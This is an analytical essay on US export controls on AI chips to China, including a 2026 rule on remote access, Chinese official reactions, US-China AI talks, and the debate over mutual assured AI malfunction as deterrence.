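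For years, renting computing capacity was largely lawful. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity exports nothing because it ships nothing to the user. After the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule without replacing it, data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where companies could buy the chips without a licence.

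The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It filed the text for public inspection the next day, and the rule took effect on the 19th. According to the announcement, the rule is meant to ensure that companies cannot get round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

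According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China more than 12 million TPP of computing. Data centres that share work through a network count as one. A data centre that later takes on Chinese customers may need permission for chips it already has. One that was serving Chinese companies above the limit before November has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

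The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures are right because a Blackwell chip, the more advanced kind, has more than twice the TPP. Run for 90 days at 40% of capacity, 750 H200s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half a percent of what Solstice could do in that time. That is enough to run a popular service or train a modest model, but not to train one near the frontier. A customer could rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites, but linking them for one training run would make them subject to the rule.

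BIS left "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, out of the rule. The rule is therefore aimed at advanced AI rather than at Chinese online business as a whole. To deal with smuggling, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. This exemption lets American cloud companies keep building in Malaysia, which gives them an advantage over local competitors.

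The rule may not survive in this form. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which passed the House in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. WilmerHale argues that this support implied that BIS thought existing law was not enough. The timing also had little to do with AI strategy. A few days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, wrote on X that the controversy had driven the rule.

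The administration was also openly divided. BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he added, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

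### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI has the most useful public figures on computing power. It catalogues large clusters of AI chips from company announcements, news reports and other public sources. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the catalogue and China had about 15%. The catalogue covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators have reasons not to disclose what they own. It also assigns each cluster to the country where it is located, so a data centre in Malaysia whose customers are Chinese doesn't count as Chinese.

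The gap in models is smaller. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch combined results from many tests into one scale, then measured how much later a Chinese model reached the same score as an American one. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests, so the gap in everyday use may be larger. Companies may also keep their best models to themselves for months, and these figures would not include those models. Both estimates predate the H200 deliveries and the November rule.

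The two gaps are more consistent than they seem. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a country with a fifth of its rival's computing would reach each level about a year later. Chinese laboratories have done somewhat better than this rough estimate, perhaps because they learn from published American research, rent chips abroad or waste less computing. But as long as computing grows at the same rate in both countries, the delay stays constant and the country behind still reaches each level.

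The controls have probably lengthened that delay. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The commission likewise blamed China's shortage of computing power mainly on the controls. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were several times higher, but if he was right, the United States approved the sale to China of more than four times Huawei's annual output in six months. Nobody can measure how far China would have got without the controls.

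Chinese companies have found ways round the limits from the start. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists early workarounds such as combining large numbers of weaker chips and selling chips with connection speeds that buyers could raise afterwards. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, though the controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than 14 or 16 nanometres. The shortage also gave Chinese customers who would have preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei.

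To exclude China altogether, the United States would have to stop it from smuggling and renting chips, hold back Chinese chip factories, and keep Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking machines complying with its controls for as long as it wanted the monopoly to last. The United States has changed its policy every few months since early 2025. The controls could still contribute to a monopoly if AI research began to accelerate itself, because a delay of seven months or a year might then be enough. But this would depend much more on how AI develops than on what BIS can enforce.

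### Would a country that wanted a monopoly sell the chips?

The sales are the best evidence against a monopoly bid. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and helps it develop better frontier models. The officials who approved the sales knew this because critics had been telling them for months. If the US government were trying to be the only one with decisive AI, the sales would undermine that goal in return for a 25% fee.

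A less noticed part of the November rule supports the same conclusion. The Diffusion Rule had created an export control on the weights of certain advanced models, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that BIS abolished this control. A state that wanted sole possession of AGI would lock up the weights first. Removing the control changed little in practice, because it was never enforced and companies guard their weights anyway, but a government that meant to use it would be unlikely to abolish it.

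The main reply is that the sales could be a way to keep China dependent. Lutnick defended the H20 sales on television in July 2025 by saying that the idea was to sell China enough that its developers got "addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best chips at home. The dependence comes mostly from software. Nvidia's chips use the company's own programming system, CUDA, and a laboratory that has written years of code for it would need months of work to move to Huawei's chips. Every order that goes to Nvidia also deprives Huawei of revenue and of complaints from demanding customers that would help it improve its chips. If the United States continues to withhold the machines for making advanced chips, China remains a customer.

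China's dependence on American chips could help the US either keep a lead or gain a monopoly. In the commercial version, America sells its second-best chips, earns the money and stays a generation ahead. In the more alarming version, it waits until decisive AI is close, then cuts off China, which has neglected its own chip industry. That plan would work only if China didn't notice it, and Lutnick has already announced the first half, creating the dependence, on television.

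The alarming version, in which Washington plans to make China dependent on American chips and then cut it off, also has a technical weakness. Washington can cut off chips that China rents but not chips that China already owns. With 879,000 H200s, China could train many large models after the last shipment. Yet the administration licensed sales to China and then restricted renting, although renting would have suited such a plan better.

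The policy hasn't produced much dependence. Beijing limited imports of the H200 to reduce its reliance on American technology, and James reports that domestic chips already dominated the market when the first H200s arrived. Washington's reversals have made this worse for Nvidia. A Chinese manager who has seen the US block the H20, release it and then offer a chip six times better, all within a year, is unlikely to build a company that depends on the next licence. Beijing can't easily tell whether the offer is a business deal or a trap, and it has good reason to fund Huawei either way.

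## How China and other states have read and answered the American language

Chinese officials have complained about American chip controls in nearly the same words since 2023. They have said very little about the American documents that mention dominance or the Manhattan Project. When they accuse the United States of wanting hegemony or a monopoly in AI, they are usually responding to a sanction or an accusation against Chinese companies.

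### What Beijing answered and what it let pass

The commission's AGI proposal seems to have drawn no official reply from China. Martina and Tong (2024) covered the proposal for Reuters the day it came out. At the next day's briefing in Beijing, reporters asked about data flows, Taiwan, Brazil and a trial in Hong Kong, according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The Reuters correspondent asked about a Pakistani military offensive. Nobody asked about AGI, and Lin didn't bring it up.

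That is only one briefing, and an embassy or a military newspaper may have commented elsewhere. A month later, Lin did criticise a Pentagon report on China's armed forces, saying it served to justify "the US desire to maintain military supremacy", according to Xinhua's *China refutes US irresponsible report on military, security developments* (2024). He may have said nothing about AGI simply because no journalist asked about the proposal.

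Chinese officials may also have discounted the proposal because of where it came from. In its August 2026 article on the commission's data report, Guancha (观察者网) called the commission hawkish and accused it of hype. Kuiken had led a delegation to China in late July, the first such visit in seven years, and complained that he was received coldly and couldn't get some meetings. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted in the article, said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Officials who see it that way will distrust it, but they are also less likely to mistake its proposals for the president's orders.

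The sharpest early criticism of the proposal came from an American, Lovely, whose *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for a Chinese race to AGI "threadbare". It also repeated a remark posted on X that it was telling that the commission hadn't called for an Apollo Project. Apollo was also a race against a rival, but it produced a moon landing that everyone could watch. Kuiken later compared his program to both projects, which suggests that he didn't attach much weight to the difference.

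Premier Li Qiang's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 is the nearest thing to a Chinese answer to the AI Action Plan, which the White House had published three days earlier, but it was probably not a reply. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China released its own action plan for global AI governance the same day. However, Li didn't name the United States, the conference takes place every July, and governments need longer than three days to prepare a new international organisation. His phrase also describes control by a small group, which could well include China, better than a monopoly held by one state.

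We found no Chinese ministry statement that names the Action Plan. A commentary in Asia Times, which is not an official Chinese source, said the plan "envisions a world controlled by all-knowing US technology". That is much closer to describing a monopoly than anything Li said.

No official Chinese reaction to the Genesis Mission has turned up either, although Trump invoked the Manhattan Project in the order. This may be partly because he signed it less than a month after he and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea, when Beijing had little reason to start a quarrel over a science program. The Chinese government also had a similar policy. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, had issued "AI Plus" guidelines, which put scientific research first among the fields that should adopt AI.

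China, by contrast, responds promptly to US chip rules. When Washington tightened its controls in October 2023, China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. It accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and "unilateral bullying" (单边霸凌), according to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *中国商务部：美应尽快取消对华半导体出口管制* (2023). Xi raised the controls with Biden in Lima in November 2024. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that he said "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of goods, was not what a major country should pursue.

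China's Foreign and Commerce ministries both answered the November 2026 US rule on remote access within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the use of American law on people outside America, in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chip*. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Chinese text of Guo's reply, in 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄* (2026), opens by repeating, almost word for word, two complaints about national security and export controls that the Commerce Ministry made in 2023.

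The formula has outlasted a change of American president and several policy reversals, so it gives little idea of how worried the people using it are. The changes from one reply to the next are more informative. In 2026 both ministries added that Washington was interfering in China's dealings with other countries. That accurately described what the new rule did, so their officials had evidently read it closely.

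### Monopoly, hegemony and containment

The table lists the main Chinese statements by the authority of the speaker.

| Speaker | Occasion | Description of American conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Meeting with Biden, November 2024 | "Small yard, high fences" |
| Li Qiang, premier | Shanghai conference, July 2025 | Names no country; fears an "exclusive game" |
| Commerce Ministry | Threat of American sanctions, July 2026 | "Hegemonism" in AI |
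| Commerce Ministry | American charges of copying, September 2026 | Pursuit of a "monopoly of the AI industry" |
| Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Journal article, September 2026 | "Some countries" restrict others' access |
| Foreign and Commerce Ministries | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Coercion, abuse of export controls |
| Global Times, state newspaper | Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Containment, a "Cold War playbook" |
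| Scholars quoted in Global Times | Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Differences that both sides must manage |

The two top leaders use the mildest language, and the accusations of hegemony and monopoly come from China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry made the hegemony accusation in late July 2026, after American officials said they would investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies, according to the headline of 中国网's *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026). In a Bulgarian version from the state broadcaster, China Media Group's *Китай критикува САЩ за "търсене на хегемонизъм в изкуствения интелект"*, the spokesman calls this typical of a search for "hegemonism in artificial intelligence". "Hegemonism" is an old word in Chinese diplomacy for a great power that pushes others around. It does not imply a monopoly, since Chinese officials used it about the Soviet Union in the 1970s,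 when everyone knew that other countries also had advanced weapons.

In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training cheaper models on the American models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies do this and that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

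This is the plainest official use of the word, but it refers to an industry. The ministry was arguing over whether Chinese companies may learn from American products, and it accused Washington of wanting to keep a market to itself. That is a weaker charge than saying the United States wants to be the only state with decisive AI, which no leader or ministry in the table says.

The accusation is also older than the American documents. In October 2023, 13 months before the commission proposed its Manhattan Project, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China declared its opposition to "technological monopolies" and to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. The first broad US chip controls had by then been in force for a year. Beijing's suspicion seems to have grown out of those controls, so the later talk of dominance can at most have confirmed it.

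Chen Yixin's article may be the best guide to how the security services think. It appeared in a journal published under China's internet regulator, and The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* (2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, quotes it. Chen wrote that some countries use their lead in AI to restrict others' access in the name of national security, and he called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers. He almost certainly finished the article before he could have read Amodei's call for a slowdown, since the two came out on the same weekend, though The Insider presents his as a response. He objects to the denial of access, and he expects a long contest more than a sudden American victory.

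Only the Global Times described something like a full monopoly bid. The Insider quoted it as saying that the slowdown was meant to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance in frontier technology and shut China out of global governance. Amodei had asked Washington to keep its chip restrictions, but he runs a private company, and two days later Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that might let China get ahead. The newspaper therefore attributed to American strategy a plan that the American president had rejected.

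Other Chinese commentators were more confident. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks in July because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. The commentators expected tighter American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They didn't seem to expect to be shut out. They could still believe that America wanted a monopoly, since a country that feels its lead slipping has more reason to block its rivals.

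The Foreign Ministry tends to present the two countries as equals, which is a diplomatic way of refusing to be dominated. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning said in September that both were major AI powers and should cooperate more, as 香港中通社's *中方：美方勿抹黑中國人工智能發展成果* (2026) reports.

### What China wants and what it does

In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in turn accuses China of seeking "global dominance" in sectors including AI. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. If that goal is compatible with other countries having good AI, so is much of the American language, and each government would have to read the other's language as charitably as it expects its own to be read.

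Chinese policy since then has focused mainly on use. The AI Plus guidelines set adoption targets for new AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets with models a year behind the best. Chan describes the Chinese approach as "full-stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications. The White House used nearly the same term for the package it wants to export, and both governments seem to hope that customers will take every part.

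The open-weight models of companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba count against a Chinese monopoly bid, just as the White House's support for such models counts against an American one. Xi has presented China abroad as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to WYSO. That openness may not last, though. Free models help the country that is behind win users from the one ahead, and Beijing could tell the companies to stop releasing them as soon as one built a model that Beijing wanted to keep private.

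China's pursuit of chip self-sufficiency is harder to interpret. In May 2024, six months before the commission reported, the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Beijing would spend this way if it expected Washington to cut off its chip supply, or if it simply wanted a chip industry, as Chinese planners have for decades. The limits on H200 imports also fit both motives.

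There is no public evidence of a Chinese state program to build AGI on the scale that the commission proposed for the United States. The closest high-level text is an April 2023 Politburo statement in which party leaders told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能. The phrase can mean either AGI or the looser "general AI", and the leaders asked for precautions against risk in the same sentence. The heads of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have explicitly named AGI as a goal.

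So a Chinese analyst looking for an American AGI program and an American looking for a Chinese one would find much the same thing: companies that want to build AGI and a government that helps them for its own reasons. Both would also have to worry about secret work. The Chinese case is somewhat harder to judge from outside because the party can direct a private company with less publicity than an American president can.

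### Countermeasures

China has answered American export controls with its own. In October 2025 it announced rules on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses case by case. The rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which Beijing had long condemned as long-arm jurisdiction.

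The two governments described the end of this episode differently. After Trump met Xi in South Korea, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, China had only suspended the controls until November 2026. China can therefore still use the controls as a threat, and can renew that threat when the suspension expires.

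China has kept using the threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still pressing Beijing in July 2026 to keep its promises on rare earths, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that recent Chinese measures were meant to deter "lawful U.S. national security actions". Pogled.info's *Китай призовава САЩ незабавно да коригират своите погрешни действия*, in Bulgarian, reports that in October the Commerce Ministry threatened to respond to American claims that Chinese AI companies had stolen trade secrets.

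Beijing has mostly used these measures for bargaining. It imposed or announced controls, got some American restrictions eased, and suspended its own. This suggests that Chinese leaders think they can change American policy without sacrificing too much, which would make less sense if they believed Washington had already decided to seek a monopoly on AI.

### Russia and Europe

Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He added that he wouldn't want anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia, which was not ahead at the time, would share its knowledge if it came first. In November 2023 he called a foreign monopoly over AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, partly because Western models reflect Western data. Putin, like Xi, was therefore speaking of monopoly before the commission wrote about AGI.

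No official Russian reply to the commission's report, the Action Plan or the Genesis order has turned up, but Moscow has reason to be concerned. Russia has little prospect of building leading models, and its standing as a great power rests heavily on nuclear weapons. It would have more to lose than almost any other country if AI made those weapons vulnerable.

European governments have mainly worried about their position as customers. When Biden's Diffusion Rule limited chip sales to some EU members in January 2025, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A month later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that America led in AI and that the administration planned to keep it that way. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen answered that global leadership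 was "still up for grabs" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment.

She treated the American claim as ordinary competition and replied with a rival bid. Europeans can read it this way because they don't expect the United States to use AI against their armed forces. They still have reason to dislike depending on American technology, and the Diffusion Rule had shown them that the United States could reduce an ally's supply of chips.

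### From Lima to Washington

Three days before the commission called for a Manhattan Project, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, KIOS reports. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI that May in Switzerland, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions. The White House announced the Lima agreement and the Chinese summary of the meeting repeated the commitment, according to Báo Gia Lai's Vietnamese report *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*.

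The commitment covers the decision to launch but not the AI that might find submarines or guide interceptors, and neither side can check it. It would somewhat reassure a government that feared accidental war, but not one that feared losing its deterrent, because a rival could keep a human in charge of every launch and still know where all of that government's missiles were.

Talks on AI resumed only in 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Fudan University AI governance centre's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) treats the phrase as China's attempt to frame the whole relationship, including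 politics and trade, and notes that the White House then repeated it. According to the same article, the White House also reported agreements on Iran and North Korea that the Chinese statements did not affirm.

The leaders also discussed AI regulation in May, and the two governments planned to hold their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents. Chip export controls were kept out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Excluding them made agreement easier but left out the subject Chinese officials had complained about most.

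Xi came to the White House four days later. In his public remarks he called both countries "leading nations in artificial intelligence" and said they had to keep AI "under human control", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that America's guardrail was its Justice Department.

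Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasts an American side that wanted to keep its lead with a Chinese side that stressed safety and oversight. The two sides differed in tone, but it is less clear that their aims differed as much. Xi didn't publicly propose a limit on how capable models may become, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in talking about responsibility. However, an American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's words reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology, so Xi may have both meant what he said and found it useful.

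By 26 September both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese state media were still writing "AI" two months later.

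Aalok Mehta of CSIS had predicted a hotline and told the Los Angeles Times that its value would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by WYSO, said that if Washington wants help with the safety of frontier AI while it restricts the computing power needed to build it, Beijing will ask what that cooperation is supposed to look like.

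### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for about an hour. It was their third meeting of the year and came three days after the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule. The public accounts of what they said about AI do not match.

Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump spoke in his opening remarks about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the trade balance and American farmers, and told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Ng does not report any mention of AI in these remarks.

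The Chinese account is more specific, though still general. According to Global Times (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The article mentions no agreement on military AI and presents his statement as his own view, not as something the two men had settled.

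In the third account, Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he ranks this among the main achievements of the trip. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his words beside Xinhua's and treats both as the same agreement. They differ, because Xi could ask for AI to stay under human control without promising anything about how his army uses it.

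Bessent's own wording also shifts, from "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a target, to "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow almost everything armed forces now plan to do with AI, since a general could approve an offensive and leave the individual strikes to machines.

Bessent may have described a real understanding that the Chinese side preferred not to publish. But the White House had also reported more than Beijing would confirm in May, so he may have presented a polite exchange as an agreement. The Lima statement is narrower than what Bessent described, but it is better evidence because both governments included it in their own accounts.

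In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He added that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. He saw no conflict between this competition and an agreement on military use, and he is right that two states can race to build a technology and still agree on limits to its use. But a Chinese official would have understood from his remarks that the United States was not willing to discuss the race itself.

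### How far the talks reassure

The talks have probably reduced the danger that an accident will be mistaken for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as they have into other organisations' systems, Beijing could ask Washington what had happened before deciding how to respond. The meetings also give Chinese leaders some recognition as equals. Beijing did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the new chip rule, even though its ministries had said two days earlier that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed.

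They offer much less to a government worried about an American monopoly. No report of these meetings mentions binding limits on AI development, inspections, or any exchange of information about how much computing each side uses to train its largest models. Trump has also ruled out global rules. The incident channel is for things that go wrong, so a laboratory that reached a decisive capability on schedule would have nothing to report through it.

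The same gap also prevents Washington from using the talks to find out whether Beijing has an AGI program. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by the Global Times, wants the United States to deal first with the friction caused by the new chip rule. If the two governments put chips on the agenda, these talks will for the first time cover the American measures that Chinese officials most often cite as evidence of hostile intent.

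## Whether a rival should infer a bid for monopoly

Chinese ministries protest against chip controls and sanctions, but seldom against the American documents. Military planners may still worry about things the ministries don't mention. They have to judge how likely it is that the United States wants to be the only country with AI that gives a decisive advantage, and whether to act before they are sure. "Superintelligence Strategy", an American paper published in March 2025, predicts that a rival in this position would turn to sabotage.

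### Why a national project would invite sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their prediction mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and one of his co-authors, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state with sole access to superintelligence could have a decisive military advantage.
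2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. The likeliest route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Once that begins, rivals can't afford to wait and see.
4. The developer might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore stand to lose whether the project succeeds or fails.
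5. AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and that most laboratories have lax security.

So rivals would try to stop the project before it finished. They would start with spying, then move to covert tampering and open cyberattacks, and might eventually fire missiles at the data centres. Under MAIM the rival strikes first, whereas nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. The rival can even strike anonymously, since the developer loses its training run whether or not the developer knows who was responsible.

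Hendrycks and his co-authors treat the commission's Manhattan Project as an example of what not to do. They write that such a project assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone). They see it as the start of "a push for a superweapon and global control" that would provoke countermeasures and undermine the stability it was supposed to secure. Most of the routes they map for how the project might end lead to serious escalation. On one route, the United States escapes sabotage and keeps control of its AI but gets no superweapon, and Beijing still condemns the attempt.

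"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the commission's proposal not quite accurately. It puts the researchers in a desert compound and makes a "strategic monopoly" the goal. The commission asked for contracts with companies and priority for their orders, and mentioned neither a compound nor a monopoly. The error matters because a planner in Beijing could easily make it too. The paper was written by well-informed Americans who could have checked the proposal, and the words "Manhattan Project" were apparently enough for them to fill in the rest.

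Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is itself "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and that its rivals are defending themselves. This argument holds only if the rivals are right that the state is seeking total dominance. If its AI project turns out to be a plan to sell more software, sabotaging it is an unprovoked attack.

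### Could a rival tell?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a state could reliably tell when a rival is about to pull ahead in AI. In his examples, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was about to pull ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Washington would then sabotage a harmless project, and China might retaliate. Or the analysts might miss a powerful new model design, and China would get superintelligence first.

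Arnold expects both kinds of error because spies can count things such as chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which satellites can't photograph. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Progress could also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to report in time. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some of them at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. Spying on them is also provocative, because a spy who can find out how far a laboratory has got can probably also steal what it has made.

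Fear makes this worse. If each government thinks the other might strike on a suspicion, each has a reason to strike earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, since rivals would be half-blind and frightened even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, leaving time to notice it. They don't think "red lines", the thresholds that would trigger sabotage, have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. If a state refused inspections and hardened its data centres against sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja think its rivals would have "ample confirmation"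 of its belligerent intentions.

This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it involves conceding most of what Arnold says about detection. If visibility is poor in any such race, a planner in Beijing has the same problem with or without MAIM. The argument about hardening seems the weakest. Companies have ordinary reasons to protect an expensive building from thieves and terrorists, and the White House wants hardened data centres for the military, so a rival would see hardening whichever purpose it served.

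Other critics focus on the red lines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that for deterrence to work, rivals must be able to monitor the lines, know where they are, and see how they relate to the outcome they want to prevent. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that MAIM's lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, makes a similar point by contrasting MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where it is obvious when somebody has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred red line is fully autonomous AI research, which may be hard to detect because it could take place in a data centre previously used to serve customers.

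### Cheap talk and costly signals

Since a rival can't see much of the work, it has to rely partly on what Americans say and do. Political scientists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, and so might make it whether or not it was true. A costly signal is an action that a state with other intentions would be unlikely to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilisation. Or they can tie their hands by committing themselves publicly, so that people at home punish them if they back down.

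A rival who discovered a secret AGI project could reason in the same way, even though the state hiding it didn't mean to send a signal. Governments don't often spend tens of billions of dollars on something they don't want. A speech about dominance is weaker evidence, because it takes only a few minutes and a president might give it whether he wanted a monopoly, a lead, or just to please his audience.

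Cheap talk can still be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can build arms, find new allies or strike first, as well as fight or give in. Hostile words are risky in such a crisis because they may provoke the target into one of the first three responses. A government that keeps using them has either accepted that risk or forgotten that foreigners are listening. The second explanation is quite plausible for the American documents.

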